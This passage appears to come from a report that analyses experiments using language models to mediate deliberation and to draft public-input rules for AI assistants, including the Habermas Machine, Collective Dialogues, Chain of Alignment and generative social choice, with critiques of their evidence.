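Length accounts for some of the preference. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, although the researchers had tried in several pilots to get the mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. After controlling for it, the researchers still found that participants agreed more with the machine's statements. They report a length-controlled result only for the agreement ratings, so the 56% figure may partly reflect a preference for longer texts. Agreement is arguably the more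 relevant measure for a process that sets an AI system's values.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements from outside. The table shows where they found a difference.

| Quality judged by outside raters | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine better |
| Free of illogical content | Machine better |
| Captures the majority's view | Machine better |
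| Avoids giving the writer's own opinion | Machine better |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference |
| Includes the minority's view | No significant difference |
| Avoids being polarising | No significant difference |

The machine's clearest advantage was that its statements were clearer and more informative. The article's one-page summary also credits it with greater "perceived fairness", which overstates the result, because raters saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions. The raters did favour the machine on one aspect of fairness, because they thought the human mediators were more likely to let their own opinions show, as a mediator with a view on Brexit might.

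These judgements suggest that people may have preferred the machine's statements partly because they were better written. Bakker and colleagues had raised the same possibility about the 2022 system, whose statements received more top ratings for quality than those of comparable models. The researchers could not tell whether good writing made people more likely to agree with a statement or whether people rated the writing more highly when they already agreed.

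People agreed with the statements partly because the statements reflected their opinions, and not only because they were well written. In the 2022 experiments, Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. If the model had been writing text that would please anybody, leaving out a person's opinion should not have changed how much that person agreed.

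The human side of the comparison was also fairly weak. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, and a professional might have done better. Each wrote a single statement without knowing how the others would vote, while the machine could choose among 16 drafts using a reward model trained on data from thousands of earlier participants. A stronger comparison would have had the mediators write several versions and try them out on the group.

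### How much the critiques helped

The mediator test had no critique stage, so it compared the machine's first attempt with the human's. In three other experiments, Tessler and colleagues asked a total of 1,692 participants to choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. Participants chose the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. Revised statements also did better in a three-week online citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such assemblies, had recruited them to be representative of the UK population.

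People may prefer a revised statement just because they worked on it and want to believe their critique achieved something, a bias psychologists call effort justification. The researchers tested for this with 245 people in 50 groups. Everybody wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that had not received them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even when the researchers controlled for length, so the content of the critiques did improve the statements.

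Participants preferred revised statements by about two to one, a wider margin than the machine's lead over the human mediators. The two figures come from different experiments and measure different things, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that letting people respond to a draft matters at least as much as whether a person or a model wrote it. A human mediator who received critiques would presumably have improved too, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

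### Against participants' own words

In a Polis-style process, a model's draft would compete with sentences the participants wrote themselves, so a human mediator is the wrong comparison for choosing between the two designs in this report.

Bakker and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the 2022 system. Each member of a four-person group wrote an opinion, then rated three statements from the model alongside the other three members' opinions, without names. Participants rated their favourite model statement above their favourite opinion from the other members 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics not used in the model's training. When the researchers compared average ratings instead, the model's statements scored higher 78% and 76% of the time, respectively.

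The model's advantage over a typical human opinion shrinks when people can pick the best opinion, even from only three. A large consultation offers many more to choose from. Suppose one participant in a hundred writes something as widely acceptable as the model's best draft. Three opinions would then have about a 3% chance of including such a text, while a thousand would almost certainly include one. The participants would still have to find it, and in Collective Constitutional AI each participant voted on only a small share of the statements.

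The opinions in the 2022 test were also at a disadvantage because their writers were only saying what they thought, while the model had to write something everyone could accept. The same people might have written quite differently if asked to propose a rule for the whole group. Most statements on Polis are closer to such proposals.

At the end of each round in the 2024 study, participants said whether the group's final statement or their own original opinion better expressed their current view. They chose the group's statement two-thirds of the time, which is impressive because people are usually somewhat attached to their own words. However, they had written their opinions in five minutes, before seeing anyone else's arguments, and some had since changed their minds.

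Later researchers have compared model-written and human-written texts in fact-checking. On the social media platform X, users can write "community notes" that add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, a requirement similar in spirit to group-aware consensus. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system much like the Habermas Machine for writing these notes. A language model wrote 100 drafts by combining existing human notes. A second model, trained on about two million past ratings, then predicted how a jury of users would judge the drafts.

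In a blind test, 42 Americans preferred the model's note to the best existing human note 75.2% of the time. The margin is larger than the 2022 system achieved against people's favourite opinions, but the researchers chose the posts in a way that favoured the model. They excluded posts where a human note had already won broad support, and used only those where their system predicted its own note would do better. The result therefore applies to posts where no human note had yet won broad support, which is where a platform would be most likely to use such a tool.

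In a smaller follow-up by De and colleagues, 20 participants preferred the winning draft to a random one from the same model 61.5% of the time, which suggests that choosing among drafts helps. Tessler and colleagues similarly credit the simulated election, more than any other part of the Habermas Machine, for the high endorsement. So the benefit of having a model write the statement comes partly from predicting votes, and organisers could use the same method to pick out promising statements by participants.

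Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made the comparison on the live platform instead of in a survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on X, each labeled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts, using more than 100,000 ratings by ordinary users. Politically moderate raters rated the model's notes about ten percentage points more helpful. The advantage was smaller among people with more extreme views, especially on the right. In the tags on their ratings, users indicated that the model's notes had more neutral language and better sources.

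Still, a smaller share of the model's notes qualified for public display, 13% against 18%. The main reason may be that they usually came later than the human notes, because X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it. The human notes therefore collected about twice as many ratings, and X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only the ratings of people who had judged every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher. By that count, 2.4% of the model's notes and 1.9% of the human notes reached the display threshold, which is not a significant difference.

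These studies all have similar results, but they aren't fully independent, because Michiel Bakker co-wrote all of them. The fact-checking results are also only indirect evidence about values. A good note depends on finding the right sources, which models do quickly and thoroughly, but no source can settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot should tell white lies.

### From policy questions to rules for AI

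In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they thought it was objective. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a research group's summary of the letter, they suspected that participants trusted it because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. Participants in the standard procedure knew that an algorithm had produced the statements. If they took this as a sign of neutrality, some of their approval was for the supposed neutrality rather than the words.

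In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), however, survey respondents were less willing to join discussions described as run by AI than those described as run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussions to be of lower quality. This does not contradict the results on X or in the DeepMind experiments, since people can dislike the idea of a machine mediator and still like what it writes. But organisers who use one may put some people off before they have read any of its statements.

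The researchers trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people endorse, then measured whether people endorsed them. That is a reasonable way to test a mediator, but a principle for training an AI system also has to guide the system's behavior. None of these experiments tested whether a model could follow the winning statements.

Dong and colleagues studied the Habermas Machine's statements for groups whose members had initially disagreed, and found that ambiguity softened strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that specific wording was more effective than vague wording at winning a small group's endorsement.

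A larger group could be different, because a statement can address each person's main concern in a group of five but not in a group of a thousand. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and his co-authors warn that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements with little substance. They also point out that it is already hard to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions includes opinions nobody expressed.

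The researchers suggest working in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then draft a statement of common ground for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at each level, which would make the process easier to check. But after the first stage, the model would be drafting mainly from its own earlier statements, and a distinction lost at one table would be hard to recover later. The researchers call for real-world tests of the idea.

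*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of related methods with more than a hundred Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The process combined language models with online dialogues and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of the participants on each side accepted the resulting set of joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. The participants were already committed to peace, and the figure doesn't show whether human drafters would have achieved less agreement. Still, the result shows that model-assisted drafting can produce text with broad support on a subject far more painful than the voting age.

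A constitution would also require many more statements. The Habermas Machine produces one paragraph in answer to one question, and each question takes a group about 15 minutes. At that rate, a group would need almost 19 hours to work through 75 principles, the number in Anthropic's public constitution. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the time required of participants as the main limit on such systems. The model makes the mediator faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save time because participants would no longer have to produce even their initial statements of opinion entirely by themselves.

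## What happens when a model turns public answers into rules for AI assistants?

The Habermas Machine writes one paragraph for a group of about five people. Rules for an AI assistant have to suit a whole population, so a model that drafts them must condense hundreds of people's answers into a list of short instructions. Andrew Konya's group tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 before it worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the process and three trials with the American public. The group ran the trials within three months as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input.

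### From answers to a draft policy

The process starts with an online discussion among 250 to 300 people on Remesh, the dialogue platform where Konya works. Facilitators explain the topic, then ask open-ended questions, such as how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. Participants type answers and vote on a sample of other people's answers, and software predicts how they would have voted on the rest.

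The estimates of support depend heavily on those predictions. A trial produced about 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or roughly 20 votes per answer. Only about a tenth of participants were aged 18 to 24, so a typical answer had perhaps two actual votes from that age group, and the software predicted the rest of its support among them.

The software then ranks the answers by *max-min bridging agreement*:

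*b* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

Here *a*₁ is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with an answer, *a*₂ is the share of the second, and so on. An answer's score depends only on the group that agrees with it least, as it does under the Rawlsian function in DeepMind's 2022 system.

The main difference from group-aware consensus on Polis is that the groups are demographic (age, gender, religion, race and political party) rather than clusters of people who voted alike. If 30% of every demographic group objects to an answer for the same reason, the answer still scores 0.70, whereas Polis might have put those objectors in their own group and given the answer a very low score.

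GPT-4 first summarises the highest-scoring answers to a question. Then, in response to a second prompt, it writes policy clauses from the summary, the answers and two sample clauses supplied by the researchers. These samples probably influenced the result, as seed statements can. Nearly every clause in the finished policies follows their format, a short title followed by an instruction. The finished policy on wars also has a clause called "Epistemic transparency", a phrase few members of the public would use, and one of the samples is titled "Maintain the highest epistemic standards".

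Each clause also gets a justification score. The software looks for the participant's answer that best supports the clause, and GPT-4 estimates how strongly the clause follows from that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then multiplies this estimate by the answer's bridging agreement to get the score. GPT-4 writes the clause before this search, so the answer listed as evidence may not be its source. GPT-4 is also rating clauses it wrote itself. And a clause that follows loosely (0.6) from a popular answer (0.8) gets the same score, 0.48, as one that follows closely (0.8) from a less popular answer (0.6).

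The human facilitators review the ranked list and the evidence, then keep 7 to 15 of the model's 30 to 40 clauses, discarding at least half. They look for clauses that are diverse and coherent as well as justified.

### One clause, from a participant's answer to the final text

Konya and colleagues published an example from the trial on vaccines that shows a clause written by GPT-4 alongside the participant's answer it was based on. They do not say what happened to that clause, but the closest one in the finished policy is "Refer to Trusted Sources".

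| Stage | What the text asked of the AI | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer | If a user clearly intends to make a health decision, prioritise "reputable medical sources" and stress consulting a professional | – |
| GPT-4's clause | Provide "links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies" | Added links and peer-reviewed studies; dropped the condition and the advice to consult a professional |
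| Doctors' feedback | Choose sources by a scientific hierarchy | Added a ranking, with medical society guidelines first and doctors' opinions last |
| Final clause | Refer to "trusted, accredited sources", in the doctors' order | Combined the general idea with the ranking |

GPT-4 made the rule broader. The participant was thinking of someone deciding on a vaccination, but the clause also covers a student writing an essay. That is probably harmless. The missing advice about professionals appears elsewhere in the finished policy, in a clause that 94% of voters supported.

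The doctors' contribution was more substantial. They had offered the ranking during the trial on medical advice, after noticing that the draft never defined a "trusted source", and nearly the same words appear in the vaccine policy. The ranking makes the policy more precise, and members of the public probably wouldn't have proposed it. But it was comparatively unpopular. The clause containing it had 73% support in the vaccine policy and 64% in the medical policy, where only one clause did worse. Voters may have felt unable to judge whether a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, should outrank a single trial, or they may have disliked seeing doctors' opinions ranked last.

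On harder questions, the drafter had to choose between participants. A screenshot from the vaccine discussion lists eleven answers, each with an estimated 55% agreement. Some participants wanted the AI to rely on public health agencies, one wanted it to use only information from the American Medical Association, several wanted both sides of the debate, and one wanted the AI to avoid the subject. The finished policy names no agency. It says that when there is no medical consensus, the AI should offer evidence from different perspectives without claiming a definitive answer. That clause had the lowest support in the vaccine policy, at 64% of voters.

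*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that "discovers" consensus among positions people have written from AI that "generates" consensus statements, and warns that the second kind risks replacing deliberation. Konya's process does both, using ranking to discover consensus and prompts to generate statements. Stopping after the ranking would have kept the public's words, but it would have left the facilitators with a list of overlapping and sometimes incompatible answers that somebody still had to turn into a policy. Participants could have done that, but the process gave them no opportunity.

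### Three trials

After the experts' revisions, another 250 to 300 people comment on each section of the policy and give reasons for and against supporting it. The facilitators revise the text again, for example to address the concerns of people who oppose it, and compile the most widely accepted reasons into a "citizens' statement". Another 1,000 people then read both documents and vote on each clause and on the whole policy.

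| Topic | Participants | Cost of recruiting them | Support for the policy | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

Each trial took about two weeks. The researchers meant the vaccine trial as a hard case, and its policy still had 72% support among Republicans and 87% among Democrats. They also had GPT-4 compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 found no conflicts, but the test was easy to pass because in 73% to 87% of the comparisons it judged the two texts unrelated.

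The figure of 1,500 participants overstates how many people shaped the text. About two-thirds took part only in the final vote, and GPT-4 wrote the text's clauses from the answers of the first 250 to 300.

The low costs cover only recruitment, not the facilitators' time, the software or the experts, whom the facilitators found through their own contacts. Konya and colleagues compare their process with citizens' assemblies, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The cheaper process gives participants less than an assembly, whose members get a much longer education in the subject and talk to one another.

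The model accounts for very little of the saving on recruitment, since a process with human drafters would need the same participants and pay them the same amount. GPT-4 does save staff time, which probably also explains how the team could finish in two weeks with two rounds of written answers to digest. For a company that wants to consult the public every few months, speed may be a better argument for using a model than savings on recruitment.

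### Supporting a policy without supporting all its clauses

In the medical trial, 75% of voters supported the policy, while support for its eleven clauses ranged from 63% to 81%. The clause figures imply that the average voter withheld support from three of the eleven. Many people evidently approved of the policy as a whole while having doubts about parts of it, so the 75% figure doesn't show how much support any particular clause had. The least popular clause was among the most consequential for users. It requires the AI to answer general medical questions with information from trusted sources and to give no diagnosis or treatment advice.

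The clause stayed in the policy because the final vote only evaluated the clauses and had no threshold for removing them. Under Anthropic's rule for its public constitution, a statement with equal support in both opinion groups needed about 85% support, and none of the eleven medical clauses reached that level. The comparison is a little unfair to the medical policy because its clauses are much longer than "The AI should not lie" and give people more to object to.

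The order of the questions may also have increased support for the policy. Facilitators asked people about each clause before asking whether they supported the whole policy. When they also asked about the whole policy at the start, support was always higher the second time. Konya and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of deliberation, since people had thought about the details. It could also be that someone who has just approved eight of eleven clauses feels inconsistent rejecting the whole policy.

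A larger problem is that voters in the medical trial were more enthusiastic about AI than the public. Of these voters, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI, against 10% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey. Support for the policy was 87% among the excited and 54% among the concerned. The researchers estimate that true support could be as much as ten points lower than they measured, and reweighting their figures to match Pew's gives about 66%. The claim that support never fell below 70% in any group also depends on the choice of groups, which did not include attitude to AI. Including it would have lowered the minimum to 54%.

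Even a perfectly representative vote would not have isolated GPT-4's contribution, because participants, experts and facilitators also shaped the approved policy, and nobody voted on a rival version drafted entirely by people. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the facilitators, who choose the questions, experts, clauses and edits, and that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm the process's legitimacy. They also concede that rules often need tighter language than theirs to be ready for direct use. They did not train a model on any of the policies.

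### Aims from the public, rules from experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, much of the same team (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) soon concluded that it had been asking the public the wrong question, because a vote on a rule mixes what people want with what they predict the rule will do. They imagine Alice, who is judging a chatbot's replies to somebody in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, but without medical training she may prefer a reply that makes survival less likely. Two people who want the same thing can also appear to disagree because they expect different consequences.

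Their solution is to ask the public about objectives and leave the rules to experts. They tried it in three areas of mental health, ranging from general information to emergencies. In each area, about 300 people suggested outcomes that a chatbot should bring about or avoid, and values it should respect. GPT-4 condensed the suggestions with the broadest support into a list, and about seven mental health experts corrected it in a workshop. About 300 people then voted on the result, partly so that the researchers could catch any place where the model or the experts had departed from the public's wishes. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group.

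The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support overall and at least 92% in every group, this time including groups defined by their attitudes to AI. A mental health policy made with the 2023 process had 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because the new process separates wishes from predictions, and that may be part of the reason. But broad aims are also easier to accept because they leave out what people argue about. For example, one objective is that the user "feels validated and reassured", and the matching rule tells the chatbot to highlight the user's strengths and positive actions. Someone could support the objective but object to the rule because it invites flattery, and the public did not vote on the rules.

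The experts did assess the rules, some of which GPT-4 had drafted, by judging whether following each one would help each objective, hurt it or make no difference. Subtracting the share who answered "hurt" from the share who answered "help" gives a score between −1 and 1. The average was 0.35, as it would be if, for example, 45% of experts expected a rule to help and 10% expected it to hurt. All the rules had positive scores, but the experts were far from unanimous.

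The researchers next turned the rules into a score for a chatbot's answers. Another model, GPT-4o, rates how well an answer follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the ratings are combined in a weighted average:

score = Σ (rating × weight) / Σ weight

A rule's weight is its average help-minus-hurt figure across the objectives. If an answer follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. Across 65 answers, the scores correlated at 0.84 with mental health experts' judgements of how well each answer served the objectives. When every rule had equal weight, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.83.

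This test, which the 2023 policies never had, is useful because it shows that a model can apply the rules roughly as experts would, though not that the public would agree with the experts' judgements. OpenAI later came closer to checking public agreement when it asked participants to rank particular answers in its work on the Model Spec.

In the study, the experts also said whether they personally supported each rule before assessing its effects. Their support had a slightly negative correlation (−0.17) with how useful the rule turned out to be for scoring answers, while their judgements of its effects had a slightly positive one (0.23). These correlations are weak and the sample is small, but they fit the argument that asking voters whether they support a rule is a poor way to find out whether it will work, even when the voters are specialists.

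### We the People: propositions on a national scale

Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, has used a model to draft statements from a much larger body of answers. Its project We the People, a partnership with the polling organisation Napolitan Institute, was about American ideals rather than AI. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes conversations with over 2,500 Americans, who answered in their own words, responded to one another and voted on propositions that AI had generated from what they said. The first conversation, on freedom and equality, had over 2,400 participants, with five from every congressional district, according to the Napolitan Institute (2025). They produced 1.6 million words, which would take one person about 107 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

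The propositions were plain and fairly short. One quoted in Power 107's *AI polling* defines equality as the same opportunity to succeed through one's own efforts, with no guarantee of the same results. Many Americans would agree with that, but it takes one side in a long-running political argument. A drafter could have worded it differently.

Participants liked the experience. The Napolitan Institute reports that 94% felt represented in the conversation, and Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40% to 68% in an hour. These figures are weak evidence that the text was accurate, because participants can tell whether a summary includes their own opinion but not whether it omits someone else's.

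Jigsaw has published the tools behind its approach, with instructions, but had not yet released the code for We the People itself. Google's model Gemini sorts the answers into topics, extracts quotes and checks its own sorting. Users can skip this check to save time, but Jigsaw recommends keeping it for real projects. Gemini then writes propositions, and a "simulated jury" predicts which participants would agree with each one. The jury serves the same purpose as the Habermas Machine's reward model, but apparently without the special training that helped that model outperform an older Gemini.

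As the main safeguard, the instructions suggest putting the top propositions to real people in a later poll. Gemini can also rewrite finished propositions in simpler language, but this optional step comes after the jury has ranked them, so the jury's predictions may no longer fit the words people see. The instructions include no step in which a person compares a proposition with the answers behind it. Konya's facilitators at least had one participant's answer beside each clause. A poll can show that people reject a proposition, but somebody would have to go back to the 1.6 million words to find out what Gemini left out.

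## Do model-written statements cover more of what people think?

A view can be lost from a value-setting process because it never reaches the ballot, because too few voters see it, or because it wins the vote but is left out of the final text. All three happened in Collective Constitutional AI. Moderators removed the proposal about reporting illegal activity, a typical voter saw perhaps a seventh of the 275 statements, and the ban on lying was lost in the rewording.

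If a model condensed the answers into a short list, everyone could vote on every item, but the model might leave out a view even if fifty people had written it.

### What participants leave out

Participants wrote roughly one statement each in 2023. Suppose ten participants hold an unusual view, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of writing a statement about it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Compromises are probably even more likely to be missing, because people tend to write the position they want rather than the one they would settle for. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Brexit referendum, which offered voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but none of the options in between.

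Popular ideas, by contrast, arrive many times in slightly different words, and votes on the repeats leave fewer votes for rarer statements. This matters because a score based on few votes is unreliable. If 34 people vote on a statement and 85% approve, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

Participants sometimes add ideas the organisers hadn't thought of, as when several asked for an AI that is accessible to disabled people. But whether a given view appears on the list depends a good deal on luck.

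### A slate that reserves room for groups

Fish and colleagues propose generative social choice, a method in which a language model predicts how much any participant would agree with any text, much as the Habermas Machine's personalised reward model does. The model also writes text to suit a given set of participants. A procedure from voting theory uses both abilities to build a slate, a small set of statements chosen together to represent a population. The statements may contradict one another, because the slate is meant to show the range of opinion rather than find a consensus.

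With 100 people and five statements, the procedure works like this:

1. The model looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it tries to maximise the 20th-highest rating among the 100.
2. The procedure adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and removes them.
3. The model writes a statement for 20 of the remaining 80 people, then for 20 of the remaining 60, and so on until everyone has a statement.

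Removing people once they have a statement stops a majority from filling the whole slate. If 60 of the 100 people think alike, they get three statements, and the other 40 get the remaining two.

The resulting guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. Let there be *n* people and a slate *W* of *k* statements, and let *u*ᵢ(α) be person *i*'s rating of statement α. The slate satisfies the guarantee if there is a way to match each person *i* to a statement ω(*i*) in *W*, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group *S*, statement α and rating θ meet all of these conditions:

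- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every *i* in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for every *i* in *S*

Here α can be any statement someone could write, whether or not anyone has proposed it. Older guarantees of this type covered only candidates on a fixed list.

In the example, *n*/*k* is 20. If 20 people would all say that a single statement captures their view "excellently", the guarantee requires that at least one of them is matched to a statement he or she rates that highly. This is weak protection for a group of exactly 20, but it gets stronger as the group grows. Any 20 dissatisfied members would break the rule, so at most 19 can be left out, and in a group of 60 at least 41 must be satisfied. A group of 15 is too small to be covered. Organisers who want to protect smaller minorities need a longer slate. With 20 statements, a group of five would be large enough.

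To prove that the procedure works, suppose that at least 20 people would all have rated a statement α at θ or higher, but all ended up with statements they rated below θ. When the procedure came to remove the first of them, the whole group was still there, so the model could have written α. It must therefore have written a statement that at least 20 people rated θ or higher. The procedure removed the 20 people who rated that statement highest, so the first member removed must also have rated it at least θ, which contradicts the assumption.

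### What the model has to get right

The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement anyone could write. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came. Given a person's written answers and ratings of four example statements, it predicted their rating of a fifth with an average error of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It did nearly as well when the two ratings were of the same statement by different people, so it was doing more than identifying popular statements.

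To test the writing, they had GPT-4o draft a statement for each random group of four people and compared it with the summaries those people had written of their own views. They scored each text by the lowest rating any group member was predicted to give it. The model's statement beat all four human ones 61% of the time, and the best of four attempts did so 79% of the time. If the model had written no better than the participants, these figures would have been 20% and 50%. But GPT-4o also predicted the ratings, so the results partly reflect its tendency to rate its own writing highly.

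GPT-4o was bad at working out which people could agree on something, so the researchers had it score each participant on 50 features drawn from the answers. They then used ordinary clustering to group people with similar scores. GPT-4o only had to write statements for a group that the clustering had already formed.

The procedure also requires the model to read everyone's opinions at once. In the example with 100 people, no procedure can give the guarantee if the model can read at most 16 people's opinions at a time. A random sample of participants is enough, however, if opinions have some structure, so that there isn't a separate statement to please every conceivable combination of people. The size of that sample doesn't depend on how many people take part. Fish and colleagues think the assumption about structure very likely holds in practice, and I see no reason to doubt it for most political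 questions.

The sample that the proof requires grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so doubling the slate multiplies the sample by at least 16.

### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on American opinion about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents, balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants answered open questions, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements and explained their ratings. They took a median of 26 minutes and wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, which gave the model far more text per person than a single sentence on Polis.

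Three of the five resulting statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The last expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. This split roughly matches national polls, in which about 63% of Americans say abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate and a second one that GPT-4o had written in one go after reading all the original answers. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

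| Result among 100 new participants | Slate from the procedure | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement captures their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Statement captures their view less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group who gave the top rating to one statement from the other slate but not to their own | 5 | 9 |

The 84% figure is impressive, but it seems to come mostly from the model and the long answers, since a single prompt did nearly as well. The last row is more relevant to minorities. Five participants gave the top rating to a statement on the other slate that would make abortion a crime in all cases, and none of them rated their own assigned statement as highly. They were too few for the guarantee to cover, so the slate could omit their exact position and still count as representative.

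The pilot also can't show that a model covers more opinion than people do, because both slates came from GPT-4o. The participants had each written a three-sentence statement, and the researchers could have picked five of those for the new sample to rate. Comparing them with GPT-4o's statements would have been most useful for deciding whether participants or a model should write the principles.

An earlier pilot, on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, was closer to the subject of AI values. Lazar and Manuali write that participants proposed norms for personalisation, rated proposals and explained their values, and that GPT-4 then wrote new statements that it predicted would attract more support. According to a follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also titled *Generative Social Choice*, the pilot involved hundreds of people and produced five statements that faithfully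 represented American views.

### Word limits and imperfect models

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit that the procedure divides among groups by size. If 80 people share 160 words, each person controls two words, so a group of 20 can claim a 40-word statement. This makes the slate's proportions easier to see. If 90% of people hold a view and 10% hold the opposite, two statements of equal length would suggest an even split, so the new guarantee gives the majority nine-tenths of the words. It also lets a small group have a short statement when the original method might have given it none.

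They also work out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels, and the statements it writes can fall δ levels short of the rating it was aiming for. Suppose also that those statements attract only a fraction γ of the supporters they could have, and that the model effectively searches only among texts up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. A group then has a claim only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as before and its members' assigned statements fall more than 2β + δ levels short. With β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1, a group must be 25% larger to have a claim, and its members can be up to two levels worse off without breaking the guarantee.

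Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on the ratings part of the guarantee. β is the largest error, and GPT-4o's average error in the abortion data was already 0.93, so the largest was probably several levels. With an error that large on a seven-level scale, the guarantee would rule out very little. In simulations, however, the slates were much more representative than the guarantee required, so the method may work well even where that cannot be proved.

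The researchers tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had submitted through Polis for improving their city. Their version had a higher average score than each of four simpler methods on all four datasets, although two of the sixteen differences were not statistically significant. For Bowling Green, it scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.06 for a single prompt containing all the comments. GPT-4o did the scoring here as well, using a different prompt, and the researchers did not ask the reviewers or residents for ratings.

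One of the simpler methods gave GPT-4o the topic and the word limit but none of the participants' texts. It usually did worst, but on reviews of an obesity drug it scored 3.15, compared with 2.75 for the method that put every review in a single prompt. A model can therefore write a plausible slate of public opinions without seeing what people wrote, so a plausible slate is not good evidence that the model used their texts.

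### Minority opinions in the summaries of 18 models

Generative social choice sets aside part of the slate for each sufficiently large group. Most organisers would probably just ask a model to summarise the answers. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 models did this. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how AI had changed people's lives.

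Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on a question and then judged a summary on four measures:

- *representativeness*: how far it reflected their own perspective
- *informativeness*: how much useful information it gave
- *neutrality*: how balanced it was
- *policy approval*: whether they would want policymakers to use it

The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score everything else from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model they tried reached only roughly 0.20. The 18 summarisers had similar overall scores, from 0.55 for a tiny open model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini.

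To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about AI in their lives, and asked both groups whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to find unusual opinions on each of the ten questions. The average gap for people with those opinions was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for people picked at random.

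They stress that the minority gap is 34 times the random one, but that ratio is not very informative, because a random gap should be close to zero. Converted back to the five-point scale that people used, a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points, and the gap on tariffs was up to about 0.6 points. These differences are noticeable, but they don't suggest that the summaries ignored minorities altogether.

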